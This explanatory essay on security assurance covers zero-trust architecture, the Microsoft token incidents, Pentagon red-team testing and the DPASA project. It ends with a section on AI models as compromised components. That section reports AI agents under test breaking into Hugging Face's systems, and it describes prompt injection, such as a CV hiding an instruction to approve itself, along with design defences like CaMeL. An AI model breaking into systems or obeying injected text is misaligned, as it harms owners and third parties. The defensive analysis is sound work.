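Rose and colleagues list seven tenets of zero trust, which they call an ideal that an organisation may not fully reach. Each tenet must be restated as a statement about a particular network before it can serve as a premise. The table gives such statements for the claim that an attacker who controls Tom's laptop can't get the payroll records. Its supporting claims, evidence and defeaters are illustrative.

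| Tenet | Claim it would support | Evidence that it is in force | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every data source and computing service as a resource | Gateways protect every copy of the payroll records | A search of the network for copies | Somebody saved a spreadsheet of salaries on a shared drive |
| Secure all communication, wherever it takes place | Tom's laptop can't read Maya's traffic | Traffic recorded inside the office | An old program sends data unencrypted |
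| Grant access for one session at a time | Tom's approval for the stock system doesn't open payroll | Attempts to reuse one session elsewhere | The attacker takes over a payroll session that Maya has opened |
| Decide by rules that consider the person, the device and the circumstances | The rules refuse Tom | A list, generated from the live rules, of everyone who can open payroll | A rule admits "all staff" by mistake |
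| Monitor the condition of every device | An infected laptop loses its access | Trials with deliberately altered laptops | The malicious software falsifies the laptop's report |
| Check identity and permission before access, and keep checking | Nobody can go around the gateway | Requests sent straight to the server | The company exempted an old system from the checks |
| Collect data on devices, traffic and requests | Staff will notice odd requests in time | Timed trials with realistic attacks | The logs leave out the requests that matter |

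How good the bound is depends largely on the permissions. On the old network, an attacker could reach the payroll server from any of the 600 laptops. If the rules admit only 12 people, an attacker who infects a laptop at random has a 2 per cent chance of getting one that the payroll gateway would accept. But Rose and colleagues expect attackers to target the accounts with access to what they want. If an attacker sends a convincing false message to all 12 people, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of falling for it, the chance that at least one does is about 72 per cent. Cutting the list to three people would reduce that chance to about 27 per cent without any new technology.

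It also matters what the attacker has taken. A thief who steals Maya's laptop on a train doesn't have her password or the phone that confirms her login, so the claim that a stolen laptop won't give access to the payroll server is fairly easy to support. But malware running on the laptop while she works can use the session she has opened. Making her confirm her identity to the gateway every 30 minutes won't stop it, because she is there to pass each check. A limit on how many records one session can read, like the one in the web shop's database, would do more to bound the loss than frequent checks.

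Some old systems can't work with a gateway of their own, so a company may put one gateway in front of a whole group. Rose and colleagues compare the space behind a gateway to an airport boarding area, where staff trust everyone because they have all passed the same checkpoint. If the payroll server shares that space with the program that prints the canteen menu, an attacker who takes over the menu program is already past the gateway that protects the payroll server.

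A wrong rule, such as "all staff may open payroll", is harder to spot because the gateway enforces it as reliably as it would the correct one. Testing can reveal the mistake only if the testers have a separate statement of who should have access, preferably from the head of personnel.

### Permitted steps to a forbidden server

An auditor might find that all 40 company servers have gateways, that every employee logs in with a second factor, and that the policy engine has evaluated every request for a month. That would be good evidence that the company has deployed the architecture, but it wouldn't show how far an attacker could get from Tom's laptop.

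Tom is allowed to open the stock system and a shared drive. The drive contains a script with the password of the nightly backup program, much like the password file that CISA's testers found at the federal agency. The backup program is allowed to read every server, including payroll. A program can't answer a prompt on a phone, and Rose and colleagues warn that software agents may face weaker identity checks than people do. If the gateways accept the backup program's password from any company laptop, the attacker can use Tom's laptop to read the payroll records, and every request will comply with the rules.

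A zero-trust architecture stops an account from opening what its rules forbid, but it doesn't stop the attacker from finding a second account among the things the first one may open. Rose and colleagues' claim that the architecture "prevents any compromised accounts or assets from moving laterally" is therefore too strong for a company like this one. Elsewhere, they say more cautiously that the tenets aim to minimise or prevent such movement.

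To support a claim about lateral movement, the company has to list everything Tom's permissions let him open, add whatever he could open with the credentials he finds there, and repeat until the list stops growing. If Tom may open two resources directly but can reach all 40 servers in three steps, the damage bound has to include all 40. The list can change whenever somebody saves a password in a file, so the calculation may be wrong within a couple of months.

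### The services behind every decision

The payroll server no longer has to trust 600 laptops, but it has to trust the services that control their access. This trusted base includes the identity system, the policy engine, the policy administrator, the service that reports device condition, and the gateways. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised policy administrator could open connections that the rules forbid. They recommend configuring and monitoring these components properly and recording every change to them, so the security argument for these components relies on preventing compromise, with some detection as backup.

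An attacker could learn a lot from these services even without controlling them. For example, the attacker could use the tool that stores the access rules to find the 12 people whose accounts can open the payroll server, and then send them the false message.

The services can also stop the company's work. Nothing connects without the policy administrator, so a fault or a flood of traffic there may shut everyone out. Rose and colleagues suggest running copies in several places or using a well-secured cloud service. Either may keep the company working, but using a cloud service puts part of the company's trusted base inside a supplier that the company probably can't inspect.

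The checks on Maya's identity, her laptop and her permissions are also not independent layers, because a forged identity may defeat all three. Two cases at Microsoft show how far such a failure can extend. Neither tested a complete zero-trust architecture, but both involved services that many organisations rely on for these checks.

### An old key and 22 organisations

When someone logs in to a cloud service, the identity system usually issues a *token*, a short digital document that names the user and carries a signature. A mail server, for example, checks the signature instead of asking for the password again. Anyone who holds the secret signing key can therefore make a token in another person's name.

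In May and June 2023, a hacking group did this with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government panel's report, links the group to China. The key should have worked only for consumer email, but a flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens made it work for business and government email too. Together, the key and the flaw exposed essentially every account worldwide on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service.

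Investigators confirmed that the group used this access to read mail at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts, including those of the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone and had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. The intrusion may have started earlier than Microsoft's published date, because the company normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days.

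Zero-trust measures at the State Department would have made little difference. The hackers didn't use the department's laptops or log in as its staff normally do, so they would still have got in even if it had inspected every laptop and required a second factor from every employee.

Microsoft intended to contain the loss of a consumer key by keeping consumer and business keys in separate systems. Then customers asked for a single place where their software could find all the current keys. Microsoft provided one but didn't adequately update the software that had to tell the two kinds apart. The containment claim was probably true when the designers made it, but this later change, made for convenience, invalidated it.

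The key was also past its planned retirement date of March 2021. Microsoft had stopped replacing consumer keys altogether that year, after the manual procedure contributed to a major outage, and it had no alarm to alert staff to the age of active keys. Microsoft's own decision, rather than an attack, had removed the limit that regular replacement puts on how long a stolen key can be used.

The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the theft. It noticed strange access to its mail on 15 June, and an alarm its staff had written went off the next day. The alarm used a log of every opened message, which only customers with a more expensive licence could get. It had given false alarms before, so the staff could easily have dismissed this one.

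Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June, and the hackers almost immediately tried to get back into the same mailboxes by phishing, which is good evidence that their access had ended. But when the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its report in March 2024, Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses about how the hackers obtained the key and still didn't know the answer, so it couldn't show that it had closed the route they used.

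### A flaw that could have been used unseen

The second case involved Entra ID, the service that many organisations use to manage their accounts and access rules. Each customer has a separate area, called a *tenant*. In July 2025, the Dutch security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found that a token he had obtained in his own test tenant also worked in others.

Mollema (2025) explains in *One Token to rule them all* that Microsoft's services used undocumented tokens to act for users when communicating with one another, and that an old interface failed to check which tenant these tokens came from. He could have acted as any user, including the most powerful administrators, in almost any customer's tenant. The exceptions were probably tenants in the separate clouds that Microsoft runs for some governments, which he couldn't test. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue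 of software vulnerabilities, gives it the maximum severity score of 10.

Entra customers write their access rules in Conditional Access, which can take account of the user, the device and the circumstances, much as the fourth tenet requires. These tokens bypassed it completely. According to Mollema, no setting could have protected a particular tenant, so following every recommendation would not have helped a customer against them. The tokens lasted for 24 hours and nobody could cancel them sooner, so the response time could have been close to a day even if a defender had spotted one at once.

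Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft had fixed it worldwide by 17 July. Nobody has reported misuse. Tom Gallagher of Microsoft's security response centre told The Stack (2025), "We found no evidence of abuse of this vulnerability".

The absence of evidence is some reason to doubt that attackers took over many tenants, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they quietly read data. Changing something in a tenant, such as creating a new administrator, usually left a record, but reading its list of users, its security settings or certain stored encryption keys left none that the customer could see. Microsoft may have internal records that customers don't, but Gallagher didn't describe them. In 2023, by contrast, the State Department had a log of who had opened which message, and without it the hackers might have gone on reading.

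A company can't repair its supplier's identity service, but it can decide what that service can open. It could encrypt its payroll archive with a key kept outside the cloud, or require a second approval from a system that doesn't accept the supplier's tokens. It could then list a compromise of the identity service as one that the archive can tolerate. For everything else, the company relies on the supplier to keep attackers out.

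### What testers found at the Pentagon

The US Defense Department has tested zero trust against skilled attackers, though its published results are limited. *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, a chapter from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, covers 49 assessments in the 2022 fiscal year. Testers routinely got through the perimeters of military networks, which supports the assumption that attackers will get in. The office had not yet seen a complete zero-trust implementation, but it judged that even a partial one "could improve" a command's ability to carry out its mission under attack, provided the defenders were well trained and experienced.

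That is an informed opinion, and the chapter gives no figures for how much less damage the testers did where commands had adopted more of the tenets. It does report that least privilege and multi-factor login remained problems across the department. If accounts have excessive permissions, a gateway that enforces those permissions does little to contain an attacker.

In the most encouraging result, testers who were given access to the networks of at least two commands couldn't break in further or move around. DOT&E credits the commands' staff with hardening their headquarters networks and doesn't attribute the result to zero trust. It also says that its testers are well short of the most capable foreign states, and that exercises seldom allow realistic damage. The result is therefore evidence that a defender can limit lateral movement, but weak evidence about which measures limited it or whether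 they would work against a stronger opponent.

Some local organisations depended entirely on defences run at a higher level and didn't know when those defences had failed. The department's contracts also didn't allow it to independently test cloud systems owned by its suppliers. An assurance case for a military service in such a cloud would have to rely on the supplier's claims about part of the trusted base.

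A later test concerned Flank Speed, the Navy's version of Microsoft's cloud office software. In spring 2024, a *purple team*, in which attackers and defenders work together, spent two months preparing and a month testing it. According to NIWC Atlantic, a Navy engineering centre that took part, the other participants included Microsoft, MITRE and an Army team that imitates enemy attacks. PEO Digital, the Navy office responsible for digital services, says the team used penetration tests and demonstrations of the service. Microsoft's knowledge of its own product was no doubt useful, but its involvement made the test less independent.

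The Pentagon divides zero trust into 152 activities. An organisation must complete 91 of them to reach the "target" level and all 152 to reach the "advanced" level, according to MeriTalk. Flank Speed completed all 91 target activities and 60 of the other 61. Randy Resnick, the department's chief zero trust officer, concluded that Flank Speed's defences "work very effectively" against the latest attacks, ExecutiveGov reports.

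The announced figure of 99 per cent is the share of activities completed (151 of 152), not the share of attacks stopped. To judge how well the defences worked, an outsider would need to know where the testers started, what they tried, how far they got and how long the defenders took to stop them. The testers may have recorded all this, but the published figures only count completed controls.

### Deadlines without damage figures

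The department's current goals also concern completed activities. In December 2025, Resnick (2025) presented slides that gave fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, as the target date for bringing ordinary and secret office systems to the target level. The date for the advanced level was 2032. The provisional dates for *operational technology*, the computers that run machinery, are 2030 and 2033. The department has published a separate list of activities and outcomes for those systems.

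One stated purpose of a zero-trust architecture is to prevent "unauthorized and unauthenticated requests for data access". On machinery, this would not cover an intruder who has an operator's genuine password. A physical limit, such as a boiler's relief valve, is still the better protection against that intruder.

Oversight has used the same measure. More than 40 parts of the department had submitted implementation plans in the second round, according to a newsletter from its chief information officer. The *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) from GAO, Congress's auditor, found that four of the 24 business computing programmes it reviewed had no plan to adopt zero trust by the 2027 deadline. It is fair to criticise a programme for lacking a plan, but having one can't show that an intruder would reach fewer servers.

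None of these assessments measured whether zero trust reduced the damage from a break-in. They counted plans or completed controls, or reported what testers observed. Rose and colleagues wrote in 2020 that measures of its success over older approaches "will also need to be developed".

The imaginary company could measure the effect of its new architecture by running the same test before and after the change. Testers would take control of 20 laptops chosen at random and try for a week to reach the payroll server from each, with equal skill and time in both rounds. If they succeeded from 14 laptops before the change and three after, the company could estimate how much the architecture had helped against a random infection. It would need a separate test that started from the laptops of the 12 people with payroll access. Both tests would have to include the systems the company had exempted, because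 Rose and colleagues expect attackers to turn to whatever the new checks don't cover.

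## How much can models and attack exercises establish?

DPASA (Designing Protection and Adaptation into a Survivability Architecture) was an American military project that specified numerically how much attackers should be able to achieve. Its engineers built an assurance case around those numbers, simulated attacks on the design, and then let professional attackers try to break the finished system.

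The project began with a DARPA challenge in 2002. Rubel, Atighetchi and colleagues (2008), in *Effective Monitoring of a Survivable Distributed Networked Information System*, describe the task as showing that an existing information system could survive "unconstrained attack" by a team with the skills of a nation state. Sanders (2007), who worked on the assurance case, reports in *Probabilistic Validation of Computer System Security* that the project took two and a half years, cost 11 million dollars and involved about 25 people.

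The system was a version of the Joint Battlespace Infosphere (JBI), which passes information between the programs that military planners use. A weather program, for example, *publishes* a forecast to a group of central servers called the core. The core sends it to every program that has *subscribed* to forecasts, and a program can *query* the core for older ones. DPASA's core had four sections, each with its own servers and a different operating system. Proxies inspected incoming messages and limited their rate. On many of the machines, *process domains* isolated programs from each other, so an attacker who took over one didn't automatically control the rest.

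### The targets

Sanders lists these requirements, among others:

- The system provides all its critical functions during a sustained attack by a top-class red team that has had three months to plan.
- It detects 95 per cent of large-scale attacks within 10 minutes and 99 per cent within four hours, with a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent.
- It keeps 95 per cent of attacks from achieving their objectives for 12 hours.

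These targets are useful because it would be clear if the system failed to meet them, but they leave some questions open. If attackers make 20 independent attempts, each with a 5 per cent chance of achieving its objective, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64 per cent. If any do succeed, the system can meet the first target only if those attacks leave every critical function working.

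Sanders also doesn't specify what the 1 per cent false-alarm target is a percentage of. If it is a percentage of all alarms, the target is extremely demanding. If it is a percentage of harmless events, a busy network could meet it and still overwhelm its analysts with false alarms.

### An argument with more than 70 boxes

The project's *argument graph* is a diagram of the whole assurance case, with more than 70 boxes. It puts the survivability requirements at the top and, below them, what the system must do to meet them, such as processing authorised messages, rejecting unauthorised activity and keeping confidential information from leaking. The engineers supported some of these claims with a simulation. The graph's lower levels show the assumptions that the simulation makes about each component and about the attacker, followed by the arguments and experiments meant to justify them.

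One branch concerns the secret keys that identify users. The claim that the keys stay secret depends on two others, that nobody can guess them and that nobody can steal them. Protection against theft relies partly on the tamperproof identity card that holds the key, and partly on the assumption that no attacker compromises the program authorised to use the card. This assumption is a prevention claim. It has its own box in the graph, whereas a reviewer could easily have missed it in a long written report.

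Another box contains the words "Absence of Insider Threat", so the case doesn't cover a planner who uses a genuine account to publish false targets. Other boxes state that attacks begin outside the platform, that a flood of traffic doesn't spread from the users' machines to the core, and that nobody compromises the hard-wired switch for cutting off a section of the core. These are all coverage claims. They may have been reasonable for a research project, but anyone running the system in a real headquarters would have to support them, and the insider claim would be especially hard to support.

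The first version of the case also concerned a design that nobody had built. Its conclusion was that the system would survive *when implemented*, and this depended on the further premise that the programmers would follow the design faithfully.

### A simulated attacker

The simulation modelled the effects of attacks rather than reproducing particular ones, because nobody knew which flaws the finished system would have. A simulated attacker takes a random time to find a flaw and another random time to work out how to exploit it. In one of Sanders's examples, the attacker finds a flaw in the first operating system after 85 minutes.

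The attacker can then use a compromised machine to attack others, but not one that has only crashed. One setting in the model controls how often components share a flaw. Another sets the probability that the defenders notice an intrusion, which drops to zero once the attacker controls the sensors. If the defenders notice, they can restart a program, reboot the machine from a clean copy or cut the machine off permanently. The model also includes attacks hidden in messages between programs.

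Sanders used it to compare designs with one to four operating systems. The table gives the approximate share of published messages that the system handled successfully.

| Operating systems | All have process domains | None have process domains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 59% |
| 2 | 78% | 52% |
| 3 | 82% | 63% |
| 4 | 83% | 61% |

With process domains, going from one operating system to four improved the result by seven percentage points. Adding process domains to the design with four operating systems improved the result by 22 points. Without process domains, extra operating systems made little consistent difference, and the design with two did worst. One possible reason is that each new operating system gives the attacker more flaws to find, and without process domains a single flaw can expose the whole machine. For an engineer with a limited budget, this suggests separating the programs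 before buying a second operating system.

No design in the table handled every message. A figure of 83 per cent doesn't show whether the system would lose a critical function, because a program may be able to resend a failed message. In *Balancing Cost and Assurance in System Development*, Schantz and Hugues (2006) claim only that the design provides critical functions "with high probability" under heavy attack.

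The percentages also depend on how fast the simulated attacker finds flaws. The engineers chose this rate after studying a public database of vulnerabilities, and varied it over the range they expected. They can use such a database to see how often people report flaws in a product, but not how long a well-funded team with three months to prepare would need to find one in this system.

A simpler calculation shows how much the choice matters. Suppose an attacker has 12 hours to find a flaw, and the time needed is random with an average of m hours. The chance of success is 1 − e^(−12/m). One design fails if the attacker finds a single flaw, and the other fails only if the attacker finds two unrelated flaws, each with that same chance of being found.

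| Average time to find a flaw | One flaw is enough | Two flaws needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 70% | 49% |
| 100 hours | 11% | 1.3% |
| 1,000 hours | 1.2% | 0.014% |

The second design is better in every row, so the owner can choose it without knowing the attacker's speed. But its risk could be anywhere from 0.014 per cent to 49 per cent, so the owner can't justify quoting a single figure. Sanders reaches a similar conclusion about the real model. He thinks extensive simulation can make comparisons between designs robust, but he answers "Unknown ???" to the question of how accurately anyone can estimate absolute security.

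In *Model-Based Evaluation*, Nicol, Sanders and Trivedi attribute the difficulty to attackers who learn and whose attacks aren't independent. They suggest that guessed attack rates can still be useful for sensitivity analysis, which means changing an input to see how much the result changes.

Even the ranking of designs holds only for the attacks in the model. An insider with valid credentials for both parts of the second design would defeat it as easily as the first, without needing to find any flaws.

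### Two defences on every path

Schantz and Hugues describe a simple rule the engineers used to decide when the design had enough protection. The team listed the attackers' objectives, worked out the paths to each one, and checked that every path had at least two overlapping defences. If a path had fewer, the team added protection, such as another copy of a component or a way to reconfigure the system after an attack. It then repeated the check and asked whether two defences were enough and whether the list of objectives was complete.

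Counting the defences on each path is a good way to find a path with only one. It doesn't measure how likely an attacker is to get through, because two defences count as two even if one stolen password gets past both. Schantz and Hugues present the rule as an initial calibration for judging confidence, and complain that software engineering has no established point at which to stop adding assurance.

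During construction, the team examined possible attacks in more detail by choosing seven goals for an attacker, such as stopping a program from publishing, reading confidential data or altering stored data, and drawing an *attack tree* for each. An attack tree divides a goal into steps and shows where the attacker needs all of several steps and where any one of them is enough. The team automatically derived 216 *minimal attacks* from the trees, which used 114 different steps in total. A minimal attack is a set of steps that achieves a goal and includes no unnecessary steps.

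For example, an attacker can read confidential data by bypassing the access controls on the network cards, compromising a user's machine, gaining higher privileges there and opening a data file. Preventing any one of these steps stops that attack. Seven of the eight minimal attacks on confidentiality include the first step, so testing the network cards' access controls is much more useful than testing a step that appears in only one attack.

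Several attacks in the trees involved flooding a network card with traffic, so the engineers also measured the lowest traffic rate that would disable the card with different numbers of access rules. Such measurements can replace guesses in the assurance case with evidence about real equipment.

Of the 216 minimal attacks, 185 (about 86 per cent) aim to stop people publishing, receiving, querying or registering. That share depends on how finely the engineers divided each step, so it can't be read as the share of real attackers who would try to do this. Blocking all 216 wouldn't show that the system is safe from every attack, because the software can combine only the steps that people have put in the trees, and one step in the confidentiality tree is labelled simply "Others".

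### The exercises at Rome

Schantz and Hugues report that two red teams attacked the finished system at a laboratory in Rome, New York, in March 2005. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Joint Battlespace Infosphere (JBI) Demonstration/Validation Exercise* (2006) reports that BBN Technologies built the protected system after beating Boeing in a design competition. It also reports that one red team came from the company Cyber Defense Agency, the other combined people from the NSA and Sandia National Laboratories, and a separate team of referees kept the score.

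Before testing the protected system, the laboratory held a baseline exercise with a relatively unsecured version. It connected the red team directly to the internal network, to imitate an insider and to avoid spending time on a firewall. The laboratory barred the red team from the network of one existing planning system because it already knew a great deal about the weaknesses there. This saved effort, but a real attacker might well have started with that network.

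For the scenario, military staff planned air operations and an airlift. The laboratory compressed 72 hours of their work into 12 to fit the exercise into duty hours. The planners' messages therefore passed through the system six times as fast as usual, and the attackers had a sixth of the usual time to interfere with them. An attack that takes two days to prepare from inside the network could succeed in the real operation but not in the exercise.

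DARPA also changed the scoring. Under the original method, one well-placed attack by the red team might have ended the mission early. The new method counted individual messages, identified those whose loss would make the mission fail, and increased the total number of messages to make the results more statistically relevant. Counting messages gives a better picture of partial damage, but if one flood of traffic stops 500 messages, the referees have still observed only one successful attack rather than 500 separate trials.

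The laboratory's report gives no results for either exercise. It doesn't state how many messages the red teams stopped, how many attacks the defenders detected within 10 minutes, or whether the system lasted 12 hours. The lessons it lists are about cheaper ways to connect old military programs to one another. Chong, Pal and colleagues, who describe the architecture, state in their summary only that an internal evaluation came before the red-team exercise. These sources don't show whether DPASA met its targets or, if it didn't, how it failed.

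Even a perfect score would have been weak support for the percentages. If the defenders had stopped all 10 attacks, their true success rate could still have been as low as 74 per cent, because at that rate they would stop 10 in a row about one time in 20. To support a claimed success rate of 95 per cent by the same standard, they would have to stop 59 attacks in a row. To support the claim of detecting 99 per cent within four hours, they would have to detect 299 in a row within that time. These calculations also assume that the attacks are independent and resemble future ones, but the attacks came from two red teams in one laboratory and weren't a random sample.

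### A claim that a test can refute

The baseline exercise was an assumed-breach test, because the attackers started inside the network. Such a test has one advantage over a test in which the attackers must break in first.

The computer scientist Cormac Herley pointed out in 2016 that an observation can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. Suppose testers spend a week trying to break into the web shop and fail. This doesn't prove that nobody can get in, because the testers may have missed a route. If they do get in, through an old program for displaying photographs, the owner can remove that program and claim that nobody can get into the changed system. That claim is as hard to test as the original one.

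In an assumed-breach test, the owner gives the testers full control of the web server on Monday morning. If they have 2,600 customer records by the time the technician disconnects them, the claimed limit of 2,000 is false, whichever method they used. The owner can repair the fault and test the same limit again from the same starting point. Because the testers haven't spent the week getting past the firewall, a failure to exceed the limit is better evidence about the defences behind the firewall. The testers who attacked Spire, for example, learned nothing about the voting between replicas until the organisers gave them access to a replica.

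DARPA had designed earlier experiments in a similar way. *DARPA Information Assurance Program dynamic defense experiment summary* (Kewley and Bouchard, 2001) explains that each began with a carefully stated hypothesis for the testing to support or refute. The shop's owner should also write down the hypothesis beforehand, including the starting point, the limit and the time allowed. Otherwise, if 2,600 records are lost, the owner may be tempted to decide afterwards that the limit was 3,000.

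When the claim survives a test, how much that supports it depends on how likely the testers were to expose a false claim. Suppose, with invented figures, that the owner starts out 70 per cent sure of the claim, and that skilled testers would refute it 80 per cent of the time if it were false. If they fail to refute it, the owner can be 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2), or about 92 per cent, sure. With weak testers, who would expose a false claim only 20 per cent of the time, the owner should be only about 74 per cent sure.

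The owner can roughly estimate the testers' ability by secretly planting a few known weaknesses and counting how many they find. The estimate will be too high if the planted weaknesses are easier to find than the real ones.

### Short tests and restricted attackers

Attack exercises are usually too few to give reliable percentages. *Testing a collaborative DDoS defense in a red team/blue team exercise* describes exercises between attackers and defenders as very expensive and therefore rare. Its own exercise ran from October 2002 to May 2003. Large organisations conduct more. One US Army red team took part in more than 200 events in the 2018 fiscal year, according to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments*. But results from so many different events are better evidence about the army's general condition than about any one system.

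The testers also have to stop at a fixed time. In 2018, DOT&E saw a growing number of cases in which that army team needed longer to achieve its objectives. This could mean the defences had improved, but a real attacker could have carried on.

In a CISA test described in OODA Loop's *CISA Releases Red Team Assessment on Critical Infrastructure*, the testers moved between an organisation's sites and came close to its most sensitive business systems. Requests for a second login factor kept them out of one system. They had a workable plan for getting into another but ran out of time. If the owner recorded only that the testers reached neither system, the record would not show that the defences stopped them only at the first. The organisation had a mature security programme, yet it never detected the testers, even when they tried to provoke a response.

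The rules of engagement are another limit, because they seldom allow realistic damage in the Pentagon's exercises. In its review of the 2013 fiscal year, DOT&E added that some of the higher-level organisations responsible for defending the networks hadn't taken part, which made it harder to judge how much damage an attack would have done. A ban on disruption is understandable on a network that people need for their work, but it leaves the damage bound untested. If testers reach the controls of a power supply and then stop, somebody has to estimate what would have happened next. Testers can do more damage to a laboratory copy of the system, but the results are only useful if the copy is accurate.

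DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* (2019) warned that the gap in skill between the Pentagon's testers and hostile states was widening and could create false confidence. Giving testers source code and administrator access, as in DARPA's helicopter tests, partly compensates for this gap.

The starting point also limits what a test can establish. A test from the shop's web server can't show what an attacker could do from the technician's laptop, which may hold passwords that give wider access. An owner who can run only a few tests should choose starting points that are plausible and dangerous, and let someone outside the design team choose at least one.

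In an assumed-breach test, the owner gives the testers their starting point, so the test can't show how often real attackers would reach it. The yearly risk of exceeding the loss limit also depends on that frequency. If the loss exceeds its limit in 5 per cent of break-ins, the yearly risk is about 0.05 per cent for a shop with a 1 per cent chance of one break-in a year, and 5 per cent for a shop that is sure to have one.

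### How doubt adds up

A security argument can fail even if every part of it looks fairly sound. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a small part of an argument about the misuse of an AI model. They calculated that 95 per cent confidence in its conclusion would require about 99.3 per cent confidence in each of its seven components, because all seven were necessary.

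If the seven claims are independent, the chance that all are true is the product of their individual chances. With 99.3 per cent confidence in each, that is about 95.2 per cent. With 95 per cent confidence in each, it is only about 70 per cent. Barrett and colleagues expect that 99.3 per cent would be very hard to reach for claims that involve judgements about the future, and that a complete argument would need even more.

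If 70 of the boxes in DPASA's graph were independent and all were necessary, 99 per cent confidence in each would give only about 49 per cent confidence in the whole. Reaching 95 per cent overall would require about 99.93 per cent confidence in each. The real graph isn't that simple, since some boxes may support the same claim in different ways. But a reviewer who finds each box "almost certainly true" shouldn't say the same of the conclusion without doing the calculation.

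The claims may not be independent either. In that case, the owner can add up the doubts instead of multiplying the chances. Seven claims with a 5 per cent doubt about each leave a total doubt of at most 35 per cent, so the chance that all seven are true is at least 65 per cent. The chance is exactly 65 per cent if no two claims can be false together, and 95 per cent if all seven can only be false together. Independent claims give 70 per cent, which is close to the minimum.

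Shared failures help this argument, although they weaken layered defences. The argument fails if *any* claim is false, so it is less likely to fail when false claims tend to occur together. Layered defences fail only if *all* the layers fail, which shared failures make more likely.

Independence matters much more when an owner uses two separate arguments for the same claim. Suppose either a proof or a long series of tests would suffice to show that the database enforces its limit, and the owner is 90 per cent confident in each. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is 99 per cent. If half of each 10 per cent doubt comes from the possibility that both used the wrong version of the database, the chance falls to about 95 per cent. Barrett and colleagues also suggest that several diverse arguments for one claim might make high confidence easier to reach. The owner can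 make this more likely by having different people produce the arguments from different evidence.

These calculations treat the confidence in each claim as known, but it is usually someone's judgement. One team may have judged all seven claims too generously, so learning that one is false is a good reason to lower the estimates for the other six.

An owner can also gain confidence by claiming less. Barrett and colleagues compare a claim that a system poses no risk with a claim that losses have at most a given chance of exceeding a given amount. The second is weaker but easier to support. The web shop's owner might be only 70 per cent confident that a break-in would expose no more than 2,000 records, but 90 per cent confident that it would expose no more than 10,000, because an independent limit in the database cuts off all access at that number. Reporting both limits, with the confidence in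 each, would be more honest than choosing one and calling it safe.

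## Does the argument work when the compromised component is an AI model?

Suppose the web shop's owner adds an AI assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds. An attacker who wants to misuse it doesn't have to break into anything, because anyone can send the shop an email. An AI model may also act against its owner without any outside attacker. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An *agent* is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser.)

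The conditional claim can cover both cases, because it limits the loss no matter what the component does or why. But ordinary software outside the model has to enforce that limit. The other claims are harder to support for an AI model than for a web server, since many copies of a model can fail together and a restart doesn't remove what the model has learned.

### Text that redirects a model

A language model receives its developer's instructions and the material it works on as a single piece of text. In *prompt injection*, an attacker adds words to that material that redirect the model's actions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model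 may follow that instruction.

The title refers to an older attack, in which an attacker types database commands into a form on a website. Programmers can stop that attack by sending the commands and the visitor's data separately, so that the database never treats the data as commands. Language models have no such separation, because they only predict the next piece of text from all the text so far. Developers can mark some of the text as data or train the model to ignore instructions in it, but this only makes the model less likely to follow those instructions. David C concludes that developers may never completely prevent prompt injection. He bases this on how current models work, so a different kind of model might not have the problem, but the shop's owner has to choose from current models.

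A filter that stops most malicious emails doesn't change the position much, because an attacker can keep sending different ones until one gets past.

David C therefore advises designers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use, and to limit those tools with ordinary code. If the shop's assistant can open every record and write to any address, one email could expose all 40,000 records. He recommends a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes information from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. Under this rule, the assistant could open only Anna's orders while it reads her email. The owner could also cap refunds at £600 a day in the payment software, so a two-day attack would cost at most £1,200 in refunds. David C says that a language model may be unsuitable if the remaining risk is too high.

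### Planning before reading

Willison and Bista's rule is too restrictive for an assistant that has to combine a stranger's email with the owner's private files. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, allows such combinations but checks each use of the data. David C counts their work among the first major publications on limiting prompt injection through design.

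Suppose the owner asks the assistant to send a signed contract to the address in a supplier's latest email. Under CaMeL, the request goes through these steps:

1. A planning model reads the owner's request and writes a short program: find the email, extract the address, send the contract there. It doesn't read the email, so nothing in the email can add a step such as sending the customer list.
2. A second model reads the email and returns the address. It has no tools, so a malicious sentence can make it return a wrong address but can't make it send anything.
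3. The software that runs the program labels the address with its source. Any value that the program computes from the address carries the same label.
4. Before the program uses a tool, ordinary code checks a policy. If the policy allows contracts to go only to addresses from the owner's contact list, the code refuses to send this one or asks the owner first.

The separation in the first two steps wouldn't be enough, because a false address wouldn't change the plan. The program would send the contract to the attacker by a permitted route, much as the helicopter's false camera sent its navigation software a permitted message. The labels and the policy deal with false addresses.

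The argument removes the email-reading model from the trusted base, which still includes the policies, the tools, the contact list, the owner's request, and the software that runs the program and maintains the labels. The planning model also remains partly trusted. An attacker can't reach it through an email, but if it produced a harmful plan without an attacker's influence, only the policies would limit the result.

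Several attacks fall outside the bound. An email can contain a false delivery date, which the assistant then reports to the owner without misusing any tool. If the owner pastes a stranger's text into a request, the planning model will read it. And an owner who has approved 50 harmless messages in a day may approve a harmful one without reading it.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to several agents that work together and restricts what they can send one another. It compares this design with agents that each run CaMeL separately, and with agents that rely only on the models' own resistance to prompt injection. It measures usefulness on AssetOpsBench, and both usefulness and security on MultiAgentDojo, which extends AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents with prompt injections. Such a benchmark tries particular attacks, so a high score is weaker support for a damage bound than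 a check that every tool call must pass.

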